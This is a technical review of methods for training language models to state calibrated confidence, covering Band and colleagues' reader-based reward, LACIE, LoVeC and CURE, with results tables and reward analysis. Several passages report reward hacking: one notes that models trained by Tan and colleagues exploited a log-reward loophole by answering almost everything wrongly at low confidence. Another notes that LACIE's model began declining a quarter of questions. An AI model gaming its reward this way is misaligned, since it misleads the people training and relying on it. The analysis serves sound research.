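The main tests again turned questions into requests for a paragraph. Besides TriviaQA, they used Jeopardy quiz questions, SciQ (science exam questions) and BioASQ (biomedical questions written by experts). Claude 2 was the reader. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer the reader rated most likely was right, and reader ECE compares the probability the reader gave that answer with how often it was right. A paragraph that offered no answer counted as wrong with 100% confidence, so the model couldn't improve its score by avoiding the question. The last column covers 500 biographies, a task the model wasn't trained on, which Band and colleagues scored claim by claim.

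Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE. The first three rows are versions of Llama 2 7B.

| Model | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correct answers | 63.3%, 0.367 | 64.1%, 0.359 | 56.1%, 0.439 | 38.0%, 0.620 | 39.9%, 0.601 |
| Summary distillation only | 61.0%, 0.166 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 44.5%, 0.301 |
| Summary distillation, then the reader-based reward | 64.7%, 0.108 | 65.7%, 0.088 | 56.9%, 0.213 | 38.9%, 0.342 | 46.8%, 0.266 |
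| GPT-4, asked for probabilities | 77.7%, 0.212 | 78.0%, 0.207 | 68.5%, 0.304 | 62.3%, 0.356 | 76.0%, 0.210 |
| GPT-4, shown eight merged paragraphs | 80.4%, 0.119 | 80.3%, 0.130 | 70.5%, 0.225 | 61.4%, 0.281 | – |

The comparison with the model in the top row overstates the new method's advantage. That model, which got a reward whenever its paragraph contained the right answer, doesn't hedge, so it counts as 100% confident and its ECE equals its error rate. The two rows below it are a fairer comparison. The reader-based reward cut ECE on TriviaQA by about a third and raised accuracy by almost four points. Rewarding correct answers alone raised accuracy by about two points over its own starting model, so using the log score to reward appropriate doubt as well did not reduce the accuracy gain.

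Calibration was much worse outside trivia. ECE was twice as high on SciQ as on TriviaQA, and three times as high on BioASQ, at 0.342. Band and colleagues say that their method generalizes well, and it did keep its lead over the other Llama models, but its confidences on biomedical questions were still off by 34 points on average.

Prompting GPT-4 is a simpler alternative to this training. When given eight examples of the kind of merged paragraph that summary distillation uses, GPT-4 had a reader ECE within about 0.04 of the trained Llama's on the three general sets and lower than Llama's on BioASQ, and it was far more accurate. Developers who can choose their model may do better with a stronger one and good examples than with this training. Band and colleagues' result is more useful to those who have to work with a small model.

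Human readers confirmed the results on TriviaQA. Ten crowdworkers' labels for 1,008 questions gave the reward-trained model an accuracy of 60.1% and an ECE of 0.116, compared with 57.4% and 0.163 for the distilled model and 59.6% and 0.404 for the model trained for correct answers. These figures are close to Claude's, but the test was easier than real forecasting. Crowdworkers were told to take the text literally, and they saw the correct answer alongside the paragraph because they also had to mark whether the favoured answer was right. Band and colleagues had chosen fifteen of 117 people using unambiguous examples, then dropped five whose agreement with Claude fell sharply, so the remaining readers were partly selected for reading as Claude does. Even so, their confidences had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude's for the reward-trained model.

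The test shows that people can extract a confidence level from these paragraphs. It doesn't show that they make better decisions, since no participant made a decision with anything at stake. The decision guarantees also assume a reader who relies on the text as instructed.

### Claims that nobody asks about

The reward for each training paragraph depends on one question, so only the claims that bear on that question affect it. In one sample from Band and colleagues, the model was asked about the planet that a probe from the Galileo spacecraft plunged into in 1995. The model wrote that it was certain the planet was Jupiter, which earns a perfect log score. It added that it believed this was the first time anyone had sent a spacecraft to study Jupiter up close. That is wrong, because Pioneer 10 flew past Jupiter in 1973, but the error does not change the reader's forecast.

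The biography results show how well the training carries over to claims like this one. Most of the gain in calibration on the biographies came from summary distillation, which halved the ECE compared with the model trained for correct answers. The reader-based reward reduced the ECE by only a further 12%, against 35% on TriviaQA. The remaining ECE of 0.266 is also large. If the model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 73%, while 47% of its claims are true. Part of the shortfall may come from the new task rather than the narrow reward.

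Asking several questions about each paragraph would make the reward cover more of its claims. For a biography, the questions could be about a birthplace, a degree and a memoir's date, and the model wouldn't know in advance which ones would be asked. This would require a set of known answers for every topic, and step 4 would have to run for each question.

The same gap affects vague claims. Vagueness lowers the score on the question the reader gets. A text that dates the memoir only to "the mid-1990s" might lead a reader to assign 20% to each of five years, for a log score of −1.61. In the rest of the paragraph, precision isn't rewarded, so training doesn't stop the model from replacing exact details with safer generalities. This is consistent with the less precise claims that Band and colleagues noticed in the biographies. Their samples also often end with a remark that is hard to get wrong.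 In the one about the boy in the apple barrel, the model gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, then ends by saying it is certain that generations have loved the story.

Some samples also list candidates that overlap. Asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the model offered the Maxim gun at 50%, the silencer at 25% and the machine gun at 25%. The silencer is correct, which gives a log score of −1.39. But the Maxim gun is a machine gun, so the probabilities can be added to 100% only if the reader treats the answers as mutually exclusive. A surrogate reader that only adds up the numbers can't detect the overlap.

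### Readers who know something already

Band and colleagues tell readers to ignore their own knowledge, because they want to measure how people who rely heavily on the model forecast. That instruction may not be enough when the reader is a language model. If its training data included the memoir's 1995 publication date, the reader might give that year 80% after a paragraph that barely supports it. Training would then reward a paragraph that doesn't help readers who don't already know the date.

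Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) ran into this problem with *LACIE*, a similar method from about the same time. Their simulated listener had difficulty ignoring its own knowledge, especially when the speaker and the listener were the same model. They therefore deleted the answer from the text, so that the listener had to judge from the phrasing alone.

Their training is simpler than that of Band and colleagues. Mistral 7B wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a copy of Mistral 7B estimated how likely it was to accept each one. A response counts as accepted if this probability is above the median. For each question, the researchers ranked the responses in this order and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO:

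- Best: right and accepted, or wrong and rejected.
- Worse: right but rejected.
- Worst: wrong but accepted.

Above the cutoff, a response counts the same whether the listener is 70% or 99% sure, so the pairs give the model little reason to express fine differences in confidence. The log score does reward those differences.

After training, confidence taken from the listener's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral 7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama 3 70B. In a test, five people accepted wrong answers in 17 of 78 responses from the trained Mistral, against 32 of 79 from the original, and accepted right answers about equally often from both (30 times against 31). But the trained Mistral also declined or gave no usable answer to 25% of questions, up from under 1%, although none of the training examples did so.

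Judging text by its effect on a listener captures signs of confidence that a table of hedges misses, such as tone and detail. After training, Mistral added more details to its answers, and in one case it supported "December" as the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find such answers rude. Rewarding acceptance could also teach a model to sound persuasive. The ranking discourages this by treating an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome, but this only works for training questions with known answers.

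Real readers have prior knowledge, and they interpret text in different ways. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how models put uncertainty into words, criticizes most recent work in the field for overlooking how people communicate uncertainty and the biases that affect it. Band and colleagues note that most of their model's confidence statements are fairly unambiguous, such as percentages, and suggest that future work study how people interpret vaguer ones, which could allow training for particular groups of users.

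### Reader-based rewards since 2025

Much of the work on rewards for confidence directly scores the number that the model states. Damani and colleagues use squared error, and *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) calculates its reward from the stated number and a judge's verdict on the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* contrasts this with *LACIE*, which uses a listener's interpretation of the wording instead of numerical calibration against the facts. Scoring the number is easier than simulating a reader, but it requires a fixed format with one confidence for each answer or claim, while a simulated reader can score ordinary prose.

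*SelfReflect* (2025) uses a related idea to measure faithfulness. It scores a text by how well the text alone predicts the range of answers that the model gives when sampled many times. A paragraph that says "1993 or possibly 1995" scores well if most samples say 1993 and some say 1995, even if both years are wrong. The paper uses the score to test twenty recent models.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) trained a much newer model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to help people judge whether a short text came from a person or an AI system. The model wrote two to six hints about what to look for, without giving a verdict. To build the reward, the researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had seen such hints, and trained a simulator to predict what people would decide. The reward is one plus the logarithm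 of the simulator's predicted chance of a correct decision, with a floor of −5.

In a randomized test with 693 new participants, people who saw hints from the trained model were right 63.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% when the simulator had learned from a language model's decisions instead of people's. The likely reason is that the language model could already recognize AI-written text with 76.4% accuracy, while volunteers given the same kind of hints were right 51.3% of the time. Band and colleagues' approach could have the same problem, because it relies on Claude's forecasts throughout training. Claude's task there is easier, since it mostly has to find a percentage, but the problem could still arise with hedges in words, which people and models may interpret differently.

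The log reward suits forecasts better than it suits these yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the model is 70% sure that a text is AI-written. The expected reward is highest if 70% of people then call it AI-written, just as a forecast of 70% gets the highest expected log score. But with that split, the expected share of correct decisions is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, while it would be 70% if everyone called the text AI-written. Shu and colleagues chose the logarithm to penalize very misleading hints more heavily, and they suggest comparing it with a reward for predicted accuracy itself.

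Band and colleagues' model learned to write hints rather than confidence statements, and *LACIE* trained its larger models on single trivia answers. Neither study shows how Band and colleagues' reward would affect a current model's long answers. Repeating their experiment would probably require harder questions than TriviaQA's. A model that answers 95% of the questions correctly gets close to the highest possible reward for most paragraphs by stating its answer plainly, so it would learn where to hedge only from the remaining few.

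## Training a model to score each sentence as it writes

Band and colleagues' reward covers only the claims that bear on one question, whereas LoVeC (Long-form Verbalized Confidence) trains a model to rate every sentence it writes. The model writes its answer and ratings in a single pass, adding a whole number from 0 (likely wrong) to 10 (very likely right) after each sentence. Zhang and colleagues presented LoVeC at the ACL conference in July 2026. Asked about stiff person syndrome, one trained model gave an 8 to the sentence that calls it a rare autoimmune disorder, a 4 to the false claim that a lack of dopamine causes it, and a 2 to the false claim that antibiotics treat it.

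The method counts a false sentence with a low score as a success, because a reader or a program can then ignore it. It therefore doesn't try to stop the model from writing the sentence about antibiotics. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of training the model to score its sentences, one based on DPO and one on GRPO.

### Identical sentences, different numbers

For DPO, the untrained model first answers each question in ordinary prose. GPT-4o then compares every sentence with evidence from the web and rates it from 0 to 10. The preferred text is the answer with these ratings as its scores. The rejected text has the same sentences, but a program draws each score at random from the ten other numbers. For Obama, a pair might look like this:

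> Preferred: Barack Obama was born in Honolulu in 1961. (10) His memoir *Dreams from My Father* came out in 1993. (3)
>
> Rejected: Barack Obama was born in Honolulu in 1961. (4) His memoir *Dreams from My Father* came out in 1993. (8)

The sentences in each pair are the same, so the model can learn only from the scores. The pairs don't reflect the size of a mistake, so a 9 in place of a 10 counts as much as a 0 does.

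Both routes start with one round of SFT on the preferred texts, which teaches the model the format. A second round uses DPO or GRPO, or SFT again as a control. The training questions, of which there are about 5,600, all come from WildHallu, a collection of people and things that users had mentioned to chatbots.

### A log reward for every score

With GRPO, the model writes new answers throughout training, and rating them all with GPT-4o would cost too much. The judge is therefore a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the same kind of evidence. The reward is the log rule, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, but with a graded rating in place of a yes-or-no verdict. With *f* for the judge's rating and *c* for the model's score, both divided by ten, and *R* for a constant that sets the scale:

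> Reward = average over all sentences of 1 + (*f* ln *c* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *c*)) ÷ *R*

Averaging means a longer answer doesn't get a higher reward. Zhang and colleagues also describe smaller terms for format and informativeness. In their printed code, a missing or impossible score gets −30, and a true sentence gets up to 1.5 extra points. The code also stretches the main reward to widen the gap between good and bad scores. The table shows the reward for some combinations.

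| Judge's rating | Model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 33.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 27.7 |
| 0 | 7 | 23.7 |
| 0 | 9 | 17.2 |
| 0 | 10 | −31.6 |

The drop from 9 to 10 on a false sentence is more than three times as large as the drop from 0 to 9. If a sentence is either entirely true or entirely false, the model should therefore give it a 10 only when the model is more than about 98.5% sure that the sentence is true.

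This reward has the same loophole as the plain log rule, which is that a model can do well by writing a false sentence on purpose and giving it a confidence score of 0. Under the printed code, doing so earns more on average than writing any sentence that is less than about 95% likely to be true. The loophole led the models that Tan and colleagues trained to answer almost every question wrongly.

The trained models did not exploit this loophole. On WildHallu, the average sentence rating was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after GRPO, and answers shrank only from 134 words to 131. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 answers from each trained model and found no repetition or copied templates. This is probably because the training was light. It adjusted less than 1% of the model's parameters, penalized drift from the model's original behaviour, and went through the questions once. Longer training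 could give a different result.

### A fixed text and a free one

In free-form tagging, the trained model writes and scores its own answer, which is how people would use it. However, different models then score different sentences, and a model that writes mostly obvious sentences has an easier task. In iterative tagging, every model scores the same answer, which the untrained model wrote beforehand. Each model scores one sentence at a time and has access to its earlier scores. Using the same answer makes the comparison fair, and it matches the case where someone wants scores on a text that must not change. But it can't show whether training has altered what the model writes.

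The tests used 792 WildHallu questions kept out of training, biographies of 183 people (Bios), and paragraphs about people, cities, films and companies (PopQA). The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Each cell shows the values for WildHallu, Bios and PopQA, in that order, on a scale of 100. Lower is better for the Brier score and ECE-M, and higher is better for the Spearman correlation.

| Method | Brier score | ECE-M | Spearman |
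|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, simple prompt ("Vanilla") | 10.8 / 20.9 / 21.7 | 6.0 / 24.1 / 23.7 | 9.1 / 1.2 / 4.9 |
| Untrained, asked to rate a given sentence | 20.3 / 21.2 / 18.8 | 22.1 / 25.3 / 22.1 | 13.4 / 10.8 / 18.3 |
| LUQ (repeated samples) | 14.5 / 20.0 / 16.7 | 21.5 / 29.5 / 23.2 | 56.8 / 63.8 / 62.5 |
| SFT, fixed text | 9.1 / 16.6 / 18.0 | 15.2 / 25.8 / 25.9 | 51.1 / 56.0 / 52.7 |
| GRPO, fixed text | 5.7 / 8.5 / 11.3 | 2.5 / 4.2 / 6.2 | 57.0 / 64.7 / 62.8 |
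| DPO, fixed text | 6.0 / 9.0 / 9.6 | 5.0 / 7.3 / 1.7 | 60.4 / 65.6 / 63.1 |
| SFT, own text | 8.9 / 16.6 / 19.4 | 15.1 / 26.1 / 27.8 | 58.8 / 58.9 / 52.6 |
| GRPO, own text | 6.0 / 10.1 / 10.1 | 8.2 / 11.1 / 5.1 | 63.1 / 68.7 / 63.0 |
| DPO, own text | 6.3 / 9.2 / 10.3 | 5.4 / 6.1 / 4.0 | 62.1 / 67.4 / 62.6 |

Both kinds of training beat prompting by a wide margin. Vanilla's low ECE-M on WildHallu is misleading, since its scores barely rank the sentences and its ECE-M on the other two sets is about 24. A model that gave nearly every sentence the same score would show this pattern if that score were close to the average rating on WildHallu and well above the average on the other two sets.

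The trained models improve on LUQ almost entirely in calibration. On the fixed texts, GRPO's Spearman correlation is higher than LUQ's by less than one point on all three sets, and DPO's is higher by 0.6 to 3.6 points. ECE-M falls from over 20 with LUQ to single digits with the trained models. A conversion table fitted on labelled sentences would easily remove some of that difference, but the comparison uses LUQ without one.

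Zhang and colleagues write that their method beats every baseline on every measure, and that the trend also holds for Gemma 2 9B. But with Gemma on PopQA, GRPO's ECE-M on the fixed texts was 18.1, worse than LUQ's 15.1. GRPO's Spearman correlations with Gemma were still higher than LUQ's on all three sets, by 2 to 6 points.

### Imitation learns the order but stays overconfident

On the fixed WildHallu texts, SFT alone raised the Spearman correlation from 9.1 to 51.1, and GRPO added six more points. GRPO had a larger effect on calibration, lowering ECE-M from 15.2 to 2.5 over 5,667 training steps. ECE-M was still falling when training stopped.

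Imitation may leave the model overconfident because of how the model chooses a number. Suppose GPT-4o rates 60% of the sentences of some kind at 10 and the other 40% at 3, for an average of 7.2. A model that imitates these ratings learns that 10 is the most likely number. In these tests the model always wrote its most likely next word, so it would give every such sentence a 10, whereas the best single score under the GRPO reward is 7. This explanation is incomplete. By the same reasoning, DPO should be as overconfident as SFT, since its preferred texts never give these sentences a 7 either, but DPO was nearly as well calibrated as GRPO.

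Zhang and colleagues emphasize a different advantage of reinforcement learning, that it teaches the model the order of the numbers. They compared the scores each model was most likely to give after a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge. The most likely score was 10 for all three models. The next most likely were 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0 for the GRPO model, but 0 and then 1 for the SFT model. After a false sentence about the program MiniGPT4, the GRPO model's most likely scores were 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the SFT model's were 0 and then 10. These are only two sentences, but in both, the GRPO model's next most likely scores were close to its first, while the SFT model's second was at the opposite end of the scale.

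Zhang and colleagues keep GRPO's standard division by the spread of rewards in each group, which Liu and colleagues removed when they trained models in the same sentence-and-score format to match sample agreement. The division can push confidence too high when all the answers in a group make the same claim. That didn't derail training with this reward, possibly because each answer contains different sentences and the reward averages over them. GRPO was less successful in *Think Through Uncertainty*, which scores single claims. There, GRPO for calibration alone reached an AUROC of 0.602, against 0.648 for DPO.

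### Does the score describe the sentence or the topic?

A reader of one answer needs to know which of its sentences are wrong, but the Spearman correlations appear to pool sentences from all the answers. As with macro-AUROC, a model therefore also scores higher for telling famous people from obscure ones. When scores are averaged over whole passages, the fixed-text correlation on WildHallu rises to 72.5 for GRPO and 73.1 for DPO. The models are therefore better at telling reliable answers from unreliable ones than at ranking sentences, which may account for part of the sentence-level correlation.

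Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the model could no longer see the scores it had given to earlier sentences, the Spearman correlation fell from 57.0 to 43.0 with GRPO training and from 60.4 to 52.3 with DPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an earlier score serves as an anchor and helps the model concentrate on the current sentence. The earlier score could also carry forward an estimate of how well the model knows the topic. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because it also hid all the earlier text except the preceding sentence. Either way, the result contradicts their statement in the main text that earlier scores don't affect later ones. A correlation computed within each answer would show how much the scores help someone reading a single text.

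### Speed, and what sampling still adds

*LUQ* (2024) estimates confidence in each sentence by sampling other answers and checking how consistently they support it. LoVeC adds only a short tag to each sentence. On the 792 WildHallu questions, with Gemma 2 9B on one graphics processor, LoVeC finished about twenty times faster than LUQ. That figure excludes training. All the experiments together took about 1,500 processor hours, so the saving matters most to a developer who will run the model many times.

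Sampling still provides information that the trained scores lack. Zhang and colleagues averaged each LUQ score with the DPO model's score, and the Spearman correlation rose by about five points on average across two models and three datasets. They describe the loss of calibration as small and limited to a few settings, but for Llama, ECE-M rose from 6.1 to 18.0 on Bios and from 4.0 to 10.7 on PopQA. Averaging also requires repeated samples, so it loses the speed advantage of the trained scores. It makes sense for a few important texts, with a calibration correction fitted afterwards.

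### Changing the reward and the judge

The choice of reward mattered less than the choice to use reinforcement learning. These are the results on the fixed WildHallu texts:

| Reward in GRPO | Brier score | ECE-M | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 5.7 | 2.5 | 57.0 |
| Squared error | 7.0 | 8.7 | 55.1 |
| Absolute error | 8.5 | 10.8 | 54.3 |

Zhang and colleagues credit the log reward's success to its being a proper scoring rule and to its harsh penalties for overconfident errors. Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, so only the penalties can explain why the log reward beat it. Absolute error did better than theory suggests. With yes-or-no verdicts, it trains a model to state only 0 or 100%, but with graded ratings, the model scores best by stating the median of the ratings it predicts, which is often a sensible number.

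The DPO model did only slightly worse when its training ratings came from Llama 3 8B instead of GPT-4o. With Llama rating its own answers using the same evidence, the DPO model's ECE-M on the fixed texts rose from 5.0 to 9.8, and its Spearman correlation fell from 60.4 to 58.0, still above LUQ's 56.8. Zhang and colleagues describe this training as free of an outside judge, but it still requires a web page or search results for every topic, because the small model checks its answers against them rather than relying on memory.

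All the test results depend on GPT-4o's ratings. To check them, two people rated 312 sentences from WildHallu with the same instructions. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with each other, and their average had a correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's ratings. This supports the Spearman results. It is weaker evidence for the ECE-M results, because a judge that rated every sentence one point too high would have the same correlation but would shift every calibration figure. The DPO model also learned from GPT-4o's ratings before GPT-4o tested it, so it may have picked up GPT-4o's biases. The GRPO model learned from Llama's ratings and did about as well when GPT-4o tested it, so this is less of a concern.

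### Where the method is still untested

LoVeC scores whole sentences, so the reader still has to find out which part of a doubtful sentence is wrong. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead evaluate confidence claim by claim, which requires splitting the text into claims.

False claims can also get high scores. Zhang and colleagues print an answer about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 case on scientific testimony in US courts. The model gave a 5 to the false claim that every state had to adopt the new standard, but an 8 to another false claim, that the decision handed the evaluation of expert evidence to a panel of scientific advisors. Later in the same answer, it gave a 10 to the correct claim that the trial judge is the gatekeeper. Zhang and colleagues point to the 5 as a success and don't mention the 8.

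The training transferred from WildHallu to the other two long-form sets, but less well to short answers. On TriviaQA, the DPO model had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.86 for a model trained with *Rewarding Doubt*, which was trained twice on 174,000 TriviaQA questions while LoVeC was trained on none. The SFT model had the lowest ECE, 0.02, but an AUROC of only 0.56, another case of good calibration with little discrimination. All of these tests concern facts that can be checked against a page of evidence. Zhang and colleagues name code, translation, law and medicine as areas for later work.

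Both trained models are small, with eight and nine billion parameters, and the method needs access to a model's weights. Larger models may have less to gain from it. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, stated its confidence in each claim of its biographies. Without any training, its stated confidence separated reliable from unreliable claims better than scores computed from its word probabilities. For untrained Llama 3 8B, one such score was the probability that the model answers "true" when asked about a sentence. It did slightly better than the model's stated confidence on Bios and PopQA (17.3 and 23.1 in Spearman correlation, against 10.8 and 18.3). A developer with a large model should therefore test a prompt on a few hundred labelled sentences before training.

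## Training for true claims and calibrated confidence together

Zhang and colleagues train a model to give false sentences low scores, not to avoid writing them. Most developers would also like the model to stop writing false sentences, and the obvious way to get both is to add credit for true claims and credit for accurate confidence into one reward. This worked for Damani and colleagues, whose answers each contained one claim, but it works less well for long answers. GRPO gives each answer a single total reward, so differences in what the answers claim can mask differences in how well they state their confidence.

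### Many claims, one total

Suppose that a claim earns one point if it is true, plus one point minus the squared error of its confidence, and that every claim costs 0.6:

> Joint reward = sum over all claims of *y* + 1 − (*y* − *p*)² − 0.6

A claim stated at 90% confidence scores 1.39 if it is true and −0.41 if it is false. Suppose a model writes four short biographies of Obama with four claims each. Three of the claims are the same in all four biographies, and each is true and stated at 90%. The biographies differ only in the fourth claim, the date of his memoir.

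| Date of the memoir | Stated confidence | Reward for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 90% | 5.56 |
| 1995 | 90% | 5.56 |
| 1993 | 90% | 3.76 |
| 1993 | 30% | 4.48 |

The average is 4.84. The answer with the wrong date at 30% confidence gives the reader a good warning, but it scores below the average, so GRPO makes the whole answer less likely, including the 30%. GRPO reduces the probability even more for the answer with the wrong date at 90%, so the confidence still has some influence. But stating 30% instead of 90% for the wrong date adds only 0.72 points, while getting the date right adds 1.80. Real answers also differ in the number and subject of their claims, which adds noise.

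*Think Through Uncertainty* (April 2026) compared this joint reward with its own method, CURE, which trains for the two goals in separate stages.

### CURE's three stages

A model trained with CURE first reasons about the question and remarks on how sure it is of each claim it considers. It then lists the claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and a further prompt turns the list into prose. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers trained as follows:

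1. **Format.** The model learns the layout by SFT on about 3,000 examples. In these examples, Llama 3.3 70B has already adjusted the confidences to the verdicts of VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker that compares claims with search results. Supported claims get more than 0.8, unsettled ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. GRPO then rewards answers that are relevant, whose claims someone could check, and whose list matches the reasoning.
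2. **Confidence.** The model writes four answers to each of 4,000 prompts. The one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected text of a DPO pair. For the preferred text, the 70B model corrects the confidences and the remarks about certainty but leaves the claims unchanged.
3. **Truth.** GRPO rewards true claims, but the researchers apply the reward only to the words of the claims. The remarks about certainty and the numbers get no direct push in either direction.

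The checks in the format stage matter because a fact-checker can't judge some of the sentences a model lists. When asked to continue the series hydrogen, lithium, boron, one model listed, with 99% confidence, the claim that "the series" starts with the first three elements of the periodic table. The paper gives this as an example of a claim that nobody can check without knowing which series it refers to. The claim is also false, since helium is the second element.

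CURE, like LoVeC, trains on DPO pairs in which both responses make the same claims, but the rejected confidences in CURE are the model's own mistakes instead of random numbers.

### The cost of a claim

The reward in the truth stage charges a fixed cost ε for every claim:

> Factuality reward = sum over all claims of (*y* − ε), or −1 if the answer fails a check on format, relevance, checkability or consistency with the reasoning

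With ε = 0.6, the value in the main experiments, a true claim scores 0.4 and a false one scores −0.6. A claim with probability *q* of being true scores *q* − 0.6 on average, so including it raises the model's expected score only if *q* is above 0.6. This average equals the gain of a reader who acts on claims above a threshold of 0.6. With ε = 0, false claims would score 0, and the model could raise its score by writing down every guess. With ε = 1, a true claim scores 0 and a false one scores −1, so the model has no reason to write more claims than the checks require.

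On a topic the model knows poorly, this reward favours very short answers. An answer with ten claims, four of them true, scores −2, less than an answer that fails the checks, while a single claim with a 40% chance of being true loses only 0.2 on average. Even after CURE training, however, only 24.6% of the claims Qwen3-4B made in biographies were true, so it was still making many claims that lower its expected reward.

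The researchers trained models with ε from 0 to 1 and, for each model, varied the confidence cutoff below which the final answer drops a claim. They plotted average accuracy on three test sets against recall, the share of facts on a reference list that an answer contains. The curve for ε = 0.6 was the best overall. Larger values made the model cautious and lowered recall. Changing the cutoff moves a trained model along its curve without retraining. Every setting the paper calls viable beat the untrained model.

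The plot supports the claim that accuracy rose without a large loss of coverage, but only for some kinds of text. Recall was measured on FactRBench, which has a reference list for each question, while accuracy is an average over FactBench (questions that tend to provoke errors), LongFact and biographies. Accuracy rose most on the biographies, where recall wasn't measured.

### Joint reward against separate stages

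The next table gives FactBench scores for models that all start from the format stage. The joint reward is the one in the Obama example. Its group size is the number of answers GRPO compares for each prompt.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, groups of 4 | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Joint reward, groups of 16 | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
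| The same, with errors on false claims weighted more | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| GRPO for calibration only, weighted, groups of 16 | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| DPO for calibration | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO for calibration, then GRPO for truth (CURE) | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

The joint reward raised accuracy by up to six points but hardly improved the ranking of claims. About 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9. The paper offers two explanations. First, as accuracy improves, true claims come to outnumber false ones, so the model can easily score well by giving every claim high confidence. Second, the reward for a whole answer depends mostly on which claims it contains, as in the Obama example. During joint training, the calibration part of the reward rose and fell with the factuality part.

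Giving more weight to errors on false claims, which are rarer, did little to help. It also makes the score no longer a proper scoring rule, because a model can get a better expected score by misstating its confidence. If an error on a false claim counts six times as much as one on a true claim, the best confidence to state for a claim that is 90% likely to be true is 60%.

The joint reward also has a flaw that the paper doesn't discuss. An honestly stated claim receives 0.4 + *q*² on average, because the extra point in the formula more than cancels the penalty of 0.6. Adding such a claim therefore always raises the expected reward, and even a certainly false claim stated at 0% adds 0.4. Tan and colleagues' proof that correctness minus squared error is safe covers one answer to one question, but in a long answer the model also decides how many claims to make.

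Leaving out the extra point repairs this:

> Expected reward for an honest claim = *q*² − ε

A claim is then worth making only if *q* exceeds the square root of ε, which is 77% for ε = 0.6. To keep every claim that is at least 60% likely, ε should be 0.36. CURE didn't test this version. The models it tested made little use of the flaw, since their accuracy rose, but it compared them with only one joint reward, which doesn't rule out a better one.

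CURE's separate stages did best on ranking, but only by a small margin, with a modest AUROC of 0.667 against 0.621 for the best joint version. Its accuracy is half a point higher, and its Brier score is slightly worse. Its calibration is also poor. Because 84.4% of its claims are true, stating 100% confidence for every claim would give an ECE of 0.156, barely worse than CURE's 0.136. Stating 84.4% for every claim would give a Brier score of 0.132, much better than CURE's 0.195.

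### Better biographies, worse ECE

On biographies, the untrained model has the lower ECE. The researchers computed that model's confidence in each claim from the claim's word probabilities, while the other rows show stated confidence.

| Llama 3.1 8B on biographies | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, word probabilities | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.691 |
| After the format stage | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.618 |
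| After DPO for calibration | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.688 |
| After GRPO for truth (CURE) | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.676 |

The paper attributes the untrained model's good scores to its low accuracy, which matches its uniformly low confidence. That could explain the ECE but not the AUROC, because uniform confidence would rank claims no better than chance. The comparison between the rows with stated confidence is more favourable, since DPO more than halved the ECE there. Even so, the untrained model's word probabilities ranked its claims at least as well as the confidences that CURE taught.

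Almost all of the accuracy gain came from the DPO stage, even though its pairs don't differ in their claims. The stage that rewards truth added only 1.2 points. The paper concludes that aligning confidence with correctness also improves the writing itself. Another possibility is that the model learns to mention its doubts while reasoning and then leaves the doubtful claims out of its list. The number of claims per answer would help to settle this, but the published tables don't include it.

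CURE's headline gain of 39.9% on biographies is relative to L2RF, a method from Chen and colleagues (2025) that trains only for factuality. CURE's researchers took L2RF's score of 47.1% from the L2RF paper. According to Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Chen and colleagues measured the untrained Llama 3.1 8B at 25.9%, whereas CURE's researchers measured it at 45.7%. Amatya and colleagues got about 35% for the same model. All three groups used VeriScore on biographies, but the L2RF and CURE scores in the headline comparison are evidently on different scales. The rise from 45.7% to 65.9% within CURE's own tests is better evidence of improvement.

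VeriScore's errors also affect the confidences. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 of its verdicts on other models' answers. Where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If this holds for CURE's training data, the model learned to doubt many claims that the evidence supports, and the measured AUROC is too low. If 35% of the rejected claims are true and have confidences like those of other true claims, a measured 0.667 corresponds to about 0.76, and the joint version's 0.621 to about 0.69.

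### Why GRPO worked for LoVeC

GRPO gave LoVeC's models well-calibrated scores but did not improve CURE's ranking of claims, even when calibration was its only goal. These results conflict partly because calibration and ranking are different measures. LoVeC's largest gain from GRPO was in calibration rather than ranking, and in CURE's test, GRPO for calibration lowered ECE from 0.157 to 0.136 without changing AUROC. In both cases, GRPO corrected the general level of confidence better than it ranked claims.

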